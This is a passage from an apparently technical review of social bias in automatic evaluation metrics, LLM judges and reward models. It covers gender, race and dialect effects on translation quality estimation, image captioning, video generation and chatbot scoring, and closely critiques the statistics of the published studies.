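All ten metrics that Filandrianos and colleagues analysed gave significantly different scores to masculine and feminine translations. With so many pairs, even small gaps can be statistically significant, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative. The average normalized gap was over 100 per cent for UvA-MT, which prompts the language model Gemma 3, and over 70 per cent for rankedCOMET. It was under 4 per cent for the Polycand and Polyic metrics.

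These percentages cannot be compared with the ratios from Zaranis and colleagues. One positive score cannot be more than 100 per cent lower than another, so the normalization must divide the gap by something other than the higher score. If it divides by the spread of a metric's scores, for example, a metric whose scores lie close together could have a huge percentage for a small raw gap. Still, a large gap is not inevitable, since RankedCOMET and Polycand both build on the pretrained model XLM-RoBERTa but their gaps differ by a factor of more than 17.

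On GAMBIT+, most of the metrics scored masculine translations higher overall, but the feminine translation often scored higher for occupations associated with women, such as nursing, midwifery and cleaning. A general masculine bias cannot explain this reversal, so the results are evidence of occupational stereotypes in QE, which the averages on MT-GenEval could not provide. The gaps were larger for English sources than for Turkish or Finnish ones, and larger for translations into Arabic, Russian and Icelandic.

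Lavie and colleagues list "systematic gender bias" among the main weaknesses of current metrics. Their evidence for this comes only from GAMBIT+, one of four special test sets in the 2025 contest. The finding did not affect the ranking of the metrics, which was based on agreement with human ratings. WMT (2026) announced that the 2026 contest would focus on metrics that judge translations in context. Zaranis and colleagues found some of their widest gaps between feminine and masculine errors in that setting, so gains in overall accuracy there could again come mainly from sentences about men.

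### How much a ratio of 0.98 matters

A loss of 2 per cent matters because most QE scores for decent translations lie in a narrow band. If CometKiwi 22 gives a masculine translation 0.80, a ratio of 0.98 means the feminine one receives 0.784, or 0.016 less. For comparison, in another part of the WMT25 contest, Lavie and colleagues used the same model to measure how far programs could improve existing translations by correcting them. The winning program raised the average score by 0.020 and the runner-up by 0.003. In this example, choosing a feminine ending lowers a translation's score by four-fifths as much as the winning program raised the average.

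The effect on a whole test set is much smaller. If one sentence in ten mentioned a person of unstated gender, and one system always used the feminine where another always used the masculine, the two systems' average scores would differ by 0.0016. That difference could reverse the ranking of two nearly equal systems but would not hide a clear difference in quality.

The same ratio can also mean different things for different metrics. MetricX predicts an error score from 0 (no errors) to 25, which Zaranis and colleagues converted with the formula 1 − error score / 25. If the masculine translation has an error score of 1.0 and the feminine one 1.5, the converted scores are 0.96 and 0.94, and the ratio is 0.98. On the original scale, however, the feminine translation's predicted error is 50% higher. MQM, the rating scheme behind this kind of scale, usually assigns one point to a minor error and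 five to a major one, so the difference between the two translations equals half a minor error.

When bias is measured as a ratio of scores, a metric that gives high scores overall will look closer to parity. Adding 0.4 to scores of 0.50 and 0.51 changes their ratio from 0.980 to 0.989, although the same translation still scores higher by the same amount. Part of the apparent growth in masculine preference with CometKiwi's size could come from such differences in scale. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the metric's scores on ordinary translations would make the comparison fairer.

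When a program uses a metric to choose between two drafts, it matters only which draft scores higher. An average ratio of 0.98 could mean that the feminine version scores 2 per cent lower in every pair, and the program would always choose the masculine version. It could also mean that the feminine version scores 10 per cent lower in three pairs out of ten and about 1.4 per cent higher in the other seven, and the program would usually choose the feminine version. For developers who select translations this way, the share of ambiguous pairs in which the masculine version scores higher would be more useful than the ratio.

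## What happens when a biased metric selects data, outputs or models?

A gap between two scores does harm only when someone acts on it. Developers use metrics to discard training data, to pick one output from many, and to choose or train models. Researchers have tested each use at least once, and the measured effects range from about five captions in a test set to a large change in how often women appear in a video model's output.

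### Filtering training data

Translation systems learn from sentence pairs collected on the web, many of which are poor translations. Developers can filter these out by scoring each pair with a QE metric and keeping those above a threshold. Zaranis and colleagues simulated this filtering with CometKiwi 23 XXL, using the Italian translations of MT-GenEval's ambiguous sentences. At a threshold of 0.8, which they call typical, the filter kept 75 per cent of the masculine translations and 63 per cent of the feminine translations of the same English sentences. At these rates, a collection that was half feminine would become 46 per cent feminine.

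A threshold can turn a small gap in scores into a much larger gap in the share of translations kept. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and 12 per cent of translations score between 0.80 and 0.84. Lowering every score by 0.04 would remove all of them. The size of the gap depends on how many translations score close to the threshold, so the 12 points apply only to this metric, language and threshold. Zaranis and colleagues did not train a translation system on the filtered data, so their suggestion that filtering makes systems more masculine remains a conjecture.

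In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined a filter that computes CLIP's cosine similarity between a web image and its accompanying text. CLIPScore multiplies this same cosine by 2.5. Dataset builders used such filters to create LAION-5B, which was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hong and colleagues applied the filter to 12.8 million image–text pairs from the web and kept the top-scoring 30 per cent.

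A commercial face-analysis program detected exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 sampled images. Images it labelled male passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than those it labelled female. Male images outnumbered female ones by 42.1 per cent before filtering and 63.9 per cent afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41 to 38 per cent. The pattern reversed for people who looked younger than 20. Texts with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" also passed less often than texts with other identity words.

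Unlike the images in the experiments on CLIP's scores, these are not matched. Pictures of women may come more often from websites with careless descriptions, in which case removing them would be right. When Hong and colleagues grouped the faces by race, using their similarity to a labelled photo collection, the Black group passed the filter most often and the Asian group least. Yet when Abdel Magid and colleagues tested CLIP on matched images, it generally ranked Black people last. A group that CLIP penalizes on matched images is therefore not necessarily excluded from a real dataset, where the descriptions differ too.

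### Picking the best of 50 translations

A translation system can produce many drafts of one sentence and let a metric choose among them, which researchers call quality-aware decoding. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, describe the two main methods. Reranking scores each draft against the source with a QE metric and keeps the highest. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a reference-based metric u and treats the other drafts as stand-ins for a human reference:

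value of draft y = average of u(y, y′) over all sampled drafts y′

Zaranis and colleagues tested reranking with the translation model TowerInstruct on MT-GenEval's ambiguous sentences in six languages. For each sentence, they sampled 50 translations and kept the one with the highest CometKiwi score. They compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single translation by always choosing the most probable next word.

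The researchers measured gender by counting the words in the output that appear only in the feminine human translation, then subtracting the number that appear only in the masculine one. They measured quality with COMET-22, a reference-based metric, by scoring the output against each human translation.

| Decoding | Quality, feminine reference | Quality, masculine reference | Match gap |
|---|---|---|---|
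| Greedy | 86.73 | 88.45 | −45.67 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 22 | 87.66 | 89.39 | −46.84 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL | 87.46 | 89.11 | −43.47 |

(The paper describes the match gap as a difference in the number of matches. The values are probably percentage points, because an average of whole numbers over six languages could not end in .84 or .47.)

If every translation matched exactly one gender, a gap of −45.67 would mean that 73 per cent were masculine. Nearly all of this imbalance comes from the translation model. CometKiwi 22 widens the gap by 1.2 points and CometKiwi 23 XXL narrows it by 2.2. Zaranis and colleagues report no significance test for either change.

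The direction of the changes is also unexpected. The masculine preference grew with CometKiwi's size in the comparisons of matched translations, so the XXL version should have widened the gap more. One possible reason is that sampled drafts differ in many ways besides gender, and a better word elsewhere in the sentence can outweigh a penalty for a feminine ending.

Another is that greedy decoding is the wrong baseline. Suppose the model gives the masculine form of a noun a probability of 70 per cent. Greedy decoding always writes the masculine, but about 30 per cent of sampled drafts have the feminine. Picking a draft at random would therefore narrow the gap without any metric, so CometKiwi 23 XXL could favour masculine drafts and still produce a narrower gap than greedy decoding. Measuring the gap for randomly chosen drafts would separate the metric's effect from that of sampling.

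Minimum Bayes risk decoding could favour masculine outputs even with an unbiased metric. Suppose 70 per cent of the drafts are masculine, and the metric deducts an amount d whenever two drafts differ in gender. A masculine draft then loses 0.3d on average and a feminine one 0.7d, so the method selects the masculine draft if the two are otherwise equal. When most drafts are masculine, the output is therefore almost certain to be masculine.

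A metric's gender bias may also have more effect when there are more drafts to choose from. A larger pool is more likely to contain two good translations that differ only in gender, and the metric's preference then decides between them. This is a conjecture. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 drafts per sentence, but they measured translation quality, not gender. With 128 drafts, about 60 per cent of sentences had reached at least 95 per cent of their possible gain in quality, and the others were still improving.

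### Comparing a captioning model with a corrected copy

A developer comparing two captioning models would want the one with fewer gender errors to score higher. Qiu and colleagues tested whether CLIPScore ranks models this way. They took captions from FIBER, a captioning model that got the person's gender wrong in 6.3 per cent of the pictures in PAO-EvalBias, and made a corrected copy. If a caption called a woman "man" and contained no female word, they changed "man" to "woman", and they did the reverse for pictures of men. They left out captions that this rule could not correct.

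CLIPScore gave captions with and without the error the same average score, 66.2, and scored the caption with the error higher in 53.7 per cent of cases. This figure was 54.8 per cent for professions and 55.9 per cent for activities, but 39.7 per cent for objects.

The comparison seems to cover only the captions that the rule changed, since an unchanged caption would tie with itself. On COCO, the correction raised BLEU from 35.3 to 47.0, far more than changing one word in 1.4 per cent of captions could. The equal averages are therefore a real failure of CLIPScore, which did not score the corrected captions higher on average even when the test contained nothing else. But these are also the pictures on which FIBER got the gender wrong, perhaps because the person was hard to see, so the 53.7 per cent does not mean that CLIPScore gives the wrong gender higher scores in ordinary pictures.

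N-gram metrics gave the corrected captions higher scores on COCO, where the human references name the gender. CIDEr, for instance, rose from 132.2 to 147.0. But only 1.4 per cent of the captions for COCO images with a known gender were corrected, so this gain would raise the average over all those images by about 0.2. A developer who looked only at average scores could easily miss the improvement with either metric.

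### Using CLIPScore as a reward

Training on a metric's score could have a larger effect, because the model adjusts to the metric over many steps. Qiu and colleagues trained FIBER with minimum risk training. At each step, the model writes five captions for a picture, the metric scores them, and training increases the expected score:

expected score = sum over the five captions of q(y) × score(y)

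Here q(y) is the probability the model assigns to caption y, divided by the total probability of all five captions. If two captions differ only in gender, training shifts probability toward the one with the higher score. For the picture of a male nurse that CLIPScore matched better with "woman", the reward would train FIBER to use the wrong word.

On PAO-EvalBias, training with CLIPScore raised the share of gender errors from 6.3 to 6.8 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals, 6.07 to 6.52 and 6.58 to 7.03, do not overlap. Judging by their width, the test used roughly 45,000 pictures, so the model made about 220 more errors. The share of concepts with a significant gap between women and men rose from 58.6 to 61.3 per cent, an increase of about five concepts.

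The increase is small but unlikely to be due to the choice of pictures. Its cause is less certain, because Qiu and colleagues did not train with another reward on these pictures, which lack the human captions that CIDEr needs. Further training of any kind might change how FIBER uses gender words. If FIBER started writing "a man" or "a woman" where it had written "a person", it would make more gender errors without becoming more biased. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the error rate varies from run to run.

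On COCO, the researchers could compare several rewards:

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Gender errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 75.4 | 128.6 | 1.4% |
| CLIPScore | 77.6 | 130.9 | 1.6% |
| CIDEr | 75.3 | 142.2 | 1.2% |
| CLIPScore + CIDEr | 76.6 | 143.4 | 1.3% |

The order of the error rates is what one would expect if training with CLIPScore introduced gender errors and training with CIDEr corrected them, but the differences are tiny. The paper's text describes the rise on COCO from 1.4 to 1.6 per cent as significant, but its table marks only the rise on PAO-EvalBias as significant. The COCO intervals, 0.92 to 1.88 and 1.12 to 2.08 per cent, overlap widely. Their width implies about 2,300 to 2,600 images, so the rise amounts to around five captions.

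The COCO results do not establish that either reward changed the number of gender errors. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a significant difference, because both models described the same images, but a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06 even if exactly five captions changed, all from right to wrong. The improvement with CIDEr is equally small.

### Larger effects in video

The clearest evidence that a biased score can change a generator comes from video generation. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues trained a video model to score highly on reward models, which rate how well an image fits a text and how much people would like the image. Their test prompts named an activity and an ethnic group but no gender. They then labelled the gender of the person in each video by a vote among three vision-language models.

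The researchers used three existing reward models and built two more from 2.94 million pairs of images that showed a man and a woman doing the same thing. They trained one to score the man higher and the other to score the woman higher. The table gives each reward model's average preference for men in standard deviations of its scores (negative values favour women). The last column converts the published index of gender balance into the share of men.

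| Reward model | Preference for men | Men in the videos after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The two purpose-built reward models are the best test because they were trained on the same pairs of men and women with the labels reversed. The difference between 98 and 65 per cent must therefore come largely from the gender preference in the reward. The results for HPSv2.1 and PickScore also show that a biased reward can make the output more balanced if the original model has the opposite bias.

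However, the strength of the preference does not predict the size of the change. HPSv2.1 favours women by only 0.10 standard deviations, yet it reduced the share of men more than the reward model built to favour women did. If that bias caused the whole change, a developer could not safely ignore a bias this small. Some other property of HPSv2.1, such as a preference for a visual style that the video model associates with women, may also have contributed.

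The ethnicity results need correcting. Cai and colleagues report that, for prompts that said only "a person", training with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1 reduced the overrepresentation of White people. Their measure is supposed to subtract one-seventh, the equal share for seven groups, from each group's share. Several published values are below −1/7, which is impossible under that formula. The values fit if the researchers instead subtracted one divided by the number of groups that appeared in the videos, which changed with training. On this reading, 89 per cent of the people shown were White before training, 87 per cent after training with HPSv2.0, 93 per cent with HPSv2.1 and 88 per cent with PickScore. Black and East Asian people appeared before training but not after training with either version of HPS.

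These effects are much larger than those in captioning, perhaps because the training method adjusts the frames directly to raise the score, and a person's apparent gender affects many pixels in every frame. In a caption, gender may depend on one word, and the reward can influence that word only when the sampled captions differ in it.

No published study appears to have trained a translation system on a quality estimation (QE) metric and counted masculine and feminine forms before and after, so the effect of such training on gender is still a conjecture. Zaranis and colleagues warn that training on QE metrics could lead systems to produce mostly masculine forms, which women would then have to correct. Jang and colleagues expect biased scores to also affect how systems are chosen and monitored, but their main experiments measure only the scores.

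### The feedback loop

*BERTScore is Unfair* describes a longer chain of effects, in which a biased metric gives higher scores to biased generators, their texts enter the training data of later models, and those models are more biased as a result. The video experiments support the first step for one kind of generator. The paper does not test the later steps.

In a simple calculation, the loop adds much to the bias only when machine output makes up a large part of each new corpus. The calculation assumes that each new translation system reproduces the share of masculine forms in its training data, and that every corpus passes through the Italian filter with the threshold of 0.8. Each round of filtering then multiplies the ratio of masculine to feminine forms by 75/63, or 1.19. If every corpus consisted entirely of the previous system's output, an even split would become 54 per cent masculine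 after one round and about 70 per cent after five. If only a tenth of each corpus came from the previous system and the rest was evenly split human text, the share would settle at about 55 per cent, barely more than after a single round.

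## Do language-model judges and reward models react to gender, race and dialect?

Language models now do much of the scoring that BERTScore and BLEURT used to do. Tests of social bias in these newer scorers mostly change who supposedly wrote an answer or the dialect of the text, whereas the gender tests of older metrics changed the person the text describes, such as the nurse or the clerk.

### How language models score an answer

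A judge is a general-purpose language model that grades text according to written instructions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which instructs the model to act as an expert evaluator, read a question and two responses, and give the number of the better response with a brief reason. Other studies show the judge a single answer and ask for a score, often from 1 to 10. Neither format needs a reference answer, so a judge can also grade stories or advice, where two good answers may share almost no words.

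A reward model produces a number directly, without writing a verdict. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, explain that its training data consist of prompts with two completions each, one of which an annotator preferred. The usual method fits the scores r to these choices with the formula:

probability that annotators prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.73. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same probability, because only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt matters. Developers then use the scores to train chatbots by reinforcement learning.

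Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. The trained chatbot can itself serve as a reward model. Its score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after DPO to its probability before.

### Social bias among the other faults of judges

Language-model judges have well-known biases unrelated to social groups. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists several, including position bias (favouring an answer because of its place in the prompt), verbosity bias (favouring longer answers) and self-enhancement bias (favouring the judge's own output). Position bias can easily be mistaken for social bias. If a judge tends to choose the first response and the woman's response always comes first, the judge will seem to favour women. A sound test therefore presents each pair of responses in both orders.

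In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a judge biased only when something irrelevant to the task sways its verdict. If a judge prefers an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7, they call this a judgment error, because the judge has misjudged the content. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias similarly and counts the author's stated social identity among the irrelevant features.

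Other studies ask language models to detect bias, which is a different task. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, showed 12 models descriptions of biased scenarios and counted how often each model called the scenarios unbiased. The average rate ranged from 3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 33 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that always answered "biased" would have scored perfectly on this test. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 labels which of two equally qualified candidates another model's decision favours.

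A model may recognise a sexist remark when asked about it and still give women's answers lower scores. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) warns that a judge used to detect bias may bring in biases from its own training data.

### Adding an identity to the better answer

Zhou and colleagues compare nine earlier studies of bias in judges and reward models. Only three cover social identity. The earliest of these, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested judges for several kinds of bias. The other two, both from 2025, tested reward models.

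Their own test, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. Zhou and colleagues put a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" in front of the better answer and leave the worse one unchanged. They then measure how often this makes the judge change its mind:

flip rate = pairs judged correctly before the addition but wrongly after it / pairs judged correctly before it

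They tested 11 judges and 7 reward models. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Type | Flip rate, gender | Flip rate, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | judge | 8.9% | 13.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | judge | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| o4-mini | judge | 18.9% | 25.5% |
| JudgeLM 7B | judge | 27.3% | 40.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | reward model | 15.2% | 21.1% |
| GRM (Llama 3 8B) | reward model | 22.4% | 20.3% |
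| Tulu 3 reward model (Llama 3.1 8B) | reward model | 33.5% | 55.0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models are particularly vulnerable to gender and race bias. The reward models' average flip rates are higher, at 26 per cent for gender and 32 per cent for race, compared with 18 and 24 per cent for the language-model judges. But the two groups' rates overlap considerably, and JudgeLM does worse than several reward models.

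It is doubtful how much of this is social bias. The results don't separate "I am a woman" from "I am a man", so they cannot show that any group does worse than another. A chatbot that begins a calculation with "I am black" is also saying something irrelevant and untrue, and a judge could reasonably mark it down for that. A control sentence such as "I am left-handed" would show how much of the flip rate comes just from adding an odd sentence.

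Some flips may also be due to instability. The paper reports flips from wrong to right only for all 12 of its biases combined. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 of 3,777 right judgments became wrong, and 291 of 727 wrong judgments became right. If a judge's decisions flip this readily in both directions, a flip rate of 10 per cent is weak evidence that it is biased against any group.

The way Zhou and colleagues filtered their pairs could make the rates too low. They started with 500 pairs for each type of bias and kept only those on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human preference after the addition, which left 327 pairs for gender and 297 for race. They wanted to remove pairs in which the edit had changed which response was better. But the filter would also remove pairs on which Gemini reacted to the identity, and other judges may react to the same ones.

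### Swapping the labels of two authors

Marioriyad and colleagues compare groups directly. They tell the judge that one response has a male author and the other a female author, then swap the labels on the same two responses and ask again. The test uses 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. Other versions label the authors as Black or White, old or young, or educated or uneducated, or date the responses to 1950 or 2025.

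The table shows how much the judge's rate of choosing the first response changes when the labels are swapped, in percentage points, for four of the six judges on the stories. A positive number means the judge favours the label named first in the column heading.

| Judge | 2025 / 1950 | Educated / uneducated | Old / young | Male / female | Black / White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
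| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 19 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 65 | 29 | −6 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 46 | 15 | −2 | 8 |

The small effects are easier to interpret because the large effects for date and education show that the judges process the labels and that the test can detect a reaction. Across both datasets, the gender effects range from about −6 to +4 points, and Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to the author's gender.

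That is a little too strong. If ten verdicts out of 100 pairs change in random directions, the standard error is about 3 points, so the gender results are compatible with either no preference or a preference of a few points. For race, Marioriyad and colleagues describe the shifts as mixed in direction, but all four judges in the table score zero or above, and so does Qwen3 235B, at 5 points. The judges may slightly favour the story whose author is labelled Black.

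Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in this measure, as they do in the stereotypical difference. The paper describes the measure as the share of verdicts that change, but the tables report a net difference, so ten changes in favor of the male label and ten against it would appear as zero.

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because Zhou and colleagues give an identity to only one of the two answers, while Marioriyad and colleagues give one to both. A judge that penalized any mention of identity equally for every group would have a high flip rate in the first test and show no effect in the second, which would explain both sets of results. But the studies used different models, and Marioriyad and colleagues tested no reward models, which had the highest flip rates in JudgeBiasBench.

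### What judges say about their reasons

Judges' explanations rarely mention the labels that affect their choices. On the stories, Claude 3 Haiku favours the "educated" author by 65 points, but only 1.5 per cent of its explanations mention education. On the factual questions, 46 per cent of Qwen3 235B's explanations mention the author's ethnicity, although its choices shift by only 3 points. No explanation from any judge mentions gender.

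This is a problem for methods that look for bias in a judge's explanations. In *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a second model reads the judge's explanations of its wrong verdicts and proposes biases that might have caused the errors. The program then edits answers to contain each proposed feature and keeps the bias if the judge's error rate rises at all. It found 14 to 48 biases per judge, such as a preference for novel information.

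The paper lists gender bias as a category known from earlier work, but its main results cover code, knowledge, maths and reasoning tasks, not social groups. If judges' explanations don't mention gender, a search for biases that starts from those explanations would probably miss a gender bias.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on single answers. GPT-4o rewrote 50 good answers in 11 ways, each meant to introduce one bias, and two of these biases concerned gender and demographic identity. Almost all the rewritten answers scored lower than the originals, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that the judges are robust.

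That reading makes sense for length, because a judge that lowers the score of a padded answer is not rewarding the padding. It may be backwards for gender. A lower score would be biased if the rewriting only made the author a woman, but right if it added a sexist remark. The average cannot distinguish these cases, but a minimal pair with a man and a woman would.

The scores also seem to depend heavily on the prompt or the run. Each rewritten answer had to score at least 9 out of 10 from a judge based on GPT-4o to enter the test, but in the main experiment GPT-4o gave the answers with factual errors an average of 4.

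### Dialect in earlier metrics

A model may have learned to ignore labels that state a writer's group, but dialect can suggest a writer's background without naming it. Research on dialect in evaluation began with text metrics, in *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* (Sun, Sellam and colleagues, 2023).

Under a strict definition, a metric is dialect-robust if it gives the same score to two outputs that mean the same thing in different dialects. Almost no neural metric could meet that standard, so Sun and colleagues require only that a metric score an output that changes the dialect above one that changes the meaning. For example, if the reference is the American phrase "as recently as April", the Indian English "recently only in April" should score higher than "as recently as May".

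The English test used sentences with features of Indian English, and American versions whose meaning a language model had altered. The Portuguese and Mandarin tests used human translations of the same English sentence into two national varieties (Brazilian and European Portuguese, mainland and Taiwanese Mandarin). The rival candidate in these tests was a machine translation of an English sentence with an altered meaning. The table shows how often each metric scored the dialect version higher.

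| Metric | Indian English | Portuguese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 53% | 59% | 59% |
| PRISM | 51% | 53% | 47% |
| BLEU | 49% | 35% | 35% |
| chrF | 46% | 35% | 36% |

BLEURT does best, but its result for English is no better than chance. BLEU and chrF, which had almost no gap on the gender pairs, do worst here. They score overlap with the reference, so they can penalize a dialect that changes several words but keeps the meaning more than a single changed word that makes the sentence false. For example, the false "As recently as May" shares three of its four words with the reference, while the dialect version, "recently only in April", shares two.

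Scoring without a reference does not solve the problem. When PRISM compared the translations with the English source, it scored the dialect version higher in 44 per cent of cases for Portuguese and 30 per cent for Mandarin. For the QE version of COMET, the figures were 54 and 53 per cent respectively. A larger underlying model helps in some languages. When Sun and colleagues trained their own metric on three sizes of the multilingual mT5 model, the rate rose from 39 to 82 per cent for Portuguese, but only from 50 to 57 per cent for Indian English.

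As with gender, a metric should not always treat every version alike. If a client asks for Brazilian Portuguese and receives European Portuguese, the score should reflect the mismatch. Sun and colleagues call this dialect awareness, and it requires giving the metric the requested dialect.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) applies the same idea to Swiss German, which has no standard spelling. The researchers paired translations that people had rated as perfect but that differed in spelling, then changed the meaning of one by hand to create a competing translation. They found that existing metrics could not reliably evaluate Swiss German, especially when scoring individual sentences.

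### Reward models and African American English

Mire and colleagues tested whether 17 reward models still scored better answers higher when the text was in African American English. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers with a set of rules for grammar and spelling.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was significant for 12 of them. In one example, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the prompt was in mainstream English, but scored "1234" higher when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

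All 17 models also scored the translated answers lower than the mainstream English originals, with an effect size d (the average gap divided by the spread of the gaps) between 0.44 and 1.03. Even when the prompt was in African American English, every model scored a mainstream answer higher than one in the same dialect as the prompt. Training on these scores would push a chatbot towards mainstream English.

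Whether that is a harm depends partly on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is more clearly a harm, since nobody wants a reward model that is worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

Results differed when Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets in African American English with mainstream versions by human translators. Six reward models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred African American English, and two showed no significant difference. However, reward models normally score responses to a prompt, and these texts had none. Some of the penalty on the rule-based translations may be for awkward writing. In earlier work, speakers of the dialect who assessed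 the spelling rules rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

A control with an equal amount of misspelling would help to separate the effect of dialect from that of noise. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) includes one for language models that solve reasoning problems, but not for reward models. On these problems, rewriting the text in African American English lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, more than random misspellings and translation into other languages, which lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

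Yang tested ten reward models by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the dialect of the question. Eight gave significantly different scores for the two dialects. On average, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems. The effects were small, with d at most 0.25.

Yang's results, which look much weaker than those of Mire and colleagues, come from a test that measures something different. A reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, so the ranking doesn't change if the dialect of the question raises or lowers every answer's score equally. Such a shift matters only when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to keep all conversations above a threshold. Mire and colleagues also changed the answers and measured whether the ranking was still right, which bears more directly on training.

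Yang also scored single words as answers to a question about "the greatest thing ever". Words found only in the dialect texts scored higher than words found only in the standard ones, so low scores for particular dialect words cannot explain the penalties for full sentences. Yang connects this with earlier findings that language models can show covert prejudice against African American English without showing open prejudice. If so, tests with labels such as "Black" and "White" could miss a bias that appears when the writing itself suggests the author's background.

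### The tasks and models tested

The tests of judges and reward models cover gender, race, age, education and dialect. They use English labels and English dialects, and the texts are mostly chatbot answers, explanations, stories and reasoning problems. None of these studies reports separate results for summaries or dialogue.

These studies also don't systematically change the name or pronoun of a person described in the text. For general judges of plain text, the closest test is the small check of GPT-4o's scores for coaching advice. The prompted translation metrics leaned towards masculine forms, so finding no effect from author labels does not rule out a bias related to gender within the text.

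The newest judges in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025. Models from 2026 appear only in other roles. Claude Opus 4.8 labels the direction of another model's bias, and Yang tested GPT-5.5 and other models on reasoning problems in African American English.

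## Where does the bias come from, and can it be removed?

A model-based metric can acquire a social bias during its underlying model's pretraining on text or later, when developers turn that model into a metric. *BERTScore is Unfair* calls the bias from pretraining intrinsic and any bias added later extrinsic. How to repair a metric depends on the source of its bias. If BLEURT's gender bias comes from BERT, starting from a less biased version of BERT should reduce it. If it comes from the human ratings BLEURT learned from, training the less biased BERT on the same ratings would bring it back.

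### The same model in different metrics

To compare the two sources, *BERTScore is Unfair* built most of its metrics on several pretrained models and averaged each version's absolute difference over the six attributes.

| Metric | Pretrained models tried | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 2 | 4.92–5.16 |
| FrugalScore | 3 | 5.07–5.35 |
| BERTScore | 5 | 5.13–6.30 |
| PRISM | 1 | 5.82 |
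| MoverScore | 3 | 7.41–7.84 |
| BLEURT | 4 | 9.84–15.16 |

The ranges for BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT do not overlap, and the paper concludes that the type of metric matters more than the pretrained model. The order is the same when all three metrics use BERT-base, with averages of 5.98 for BERTScore, 7.59 for MoverScore and 15.16 for BLEURT.

BERTScore and MoverScore apply fixed formulas to the model's vectors, so when both use the same BERT model, the difference between them should come from the formulas. A formula for comparing vectors contains no information about gender, though, and the paper describes its effect as amplifying the bias already in BERT. In the paper's alignment of "she" with "nurse", the association comes from BERT, and MoverScore's formula determines how much it affects the score. This alignment shows how amplification can happen, but one example can't establish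 how common it is.

The researchers conjecture that training on human ratings added the extra bias in BLEURT, but their own results give reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. BLEURT's gender gap is 29.97 with BERT-base but only 6.47 with the much smaller BERT-tiny, although both versions were trained on human ratings. The gap with BERT-tiny is also smaller than that of any version of MoverScore, which uses no ratings. Changing the model inside BLEURT affected the gender gap more than switching from BERTScore to BLEURT did.

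BLEURT differs from BERTScore in more than its use of human ratings. It is first trained on artificial sentence pairs, partly by predicting their BERTScore values, so it could acquire BERTScore's biases at that stage. The rescaling is also a problem because BLEURT's scores may span a narrow range.

Even unprejudiced ratings could widen the gaps. Raters take points off when one wrong word changes a sentence's meaning, so a metric trained on their ratings may learn to react strongly to single words, including pronouns. That would increase gaps in both directions, which would fit the finding that 65 per cent of BLEURT's total gap favours the stereotype, compared with 82 per cent of BERTScore's, although the two figures come from different pretrained models.

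The paper does not report a direct test, which would be to score the same sentence pairs with BLEURT after each stage of its training. If the gap appeared only after the ratings stage, that would be good evidence that the ratings introduced it.

### Which text BARTScore predicts

BARTScore uses BART without further training, so any bias in it must come from pretraining. Its gender gap still depends heavily on which text BART predicts. The table shows both directions of prediction and their average, which is the usual score. Agreement is the mean Pearson correlation with human ratings over ten language pairs from WMT's 2020 contest.

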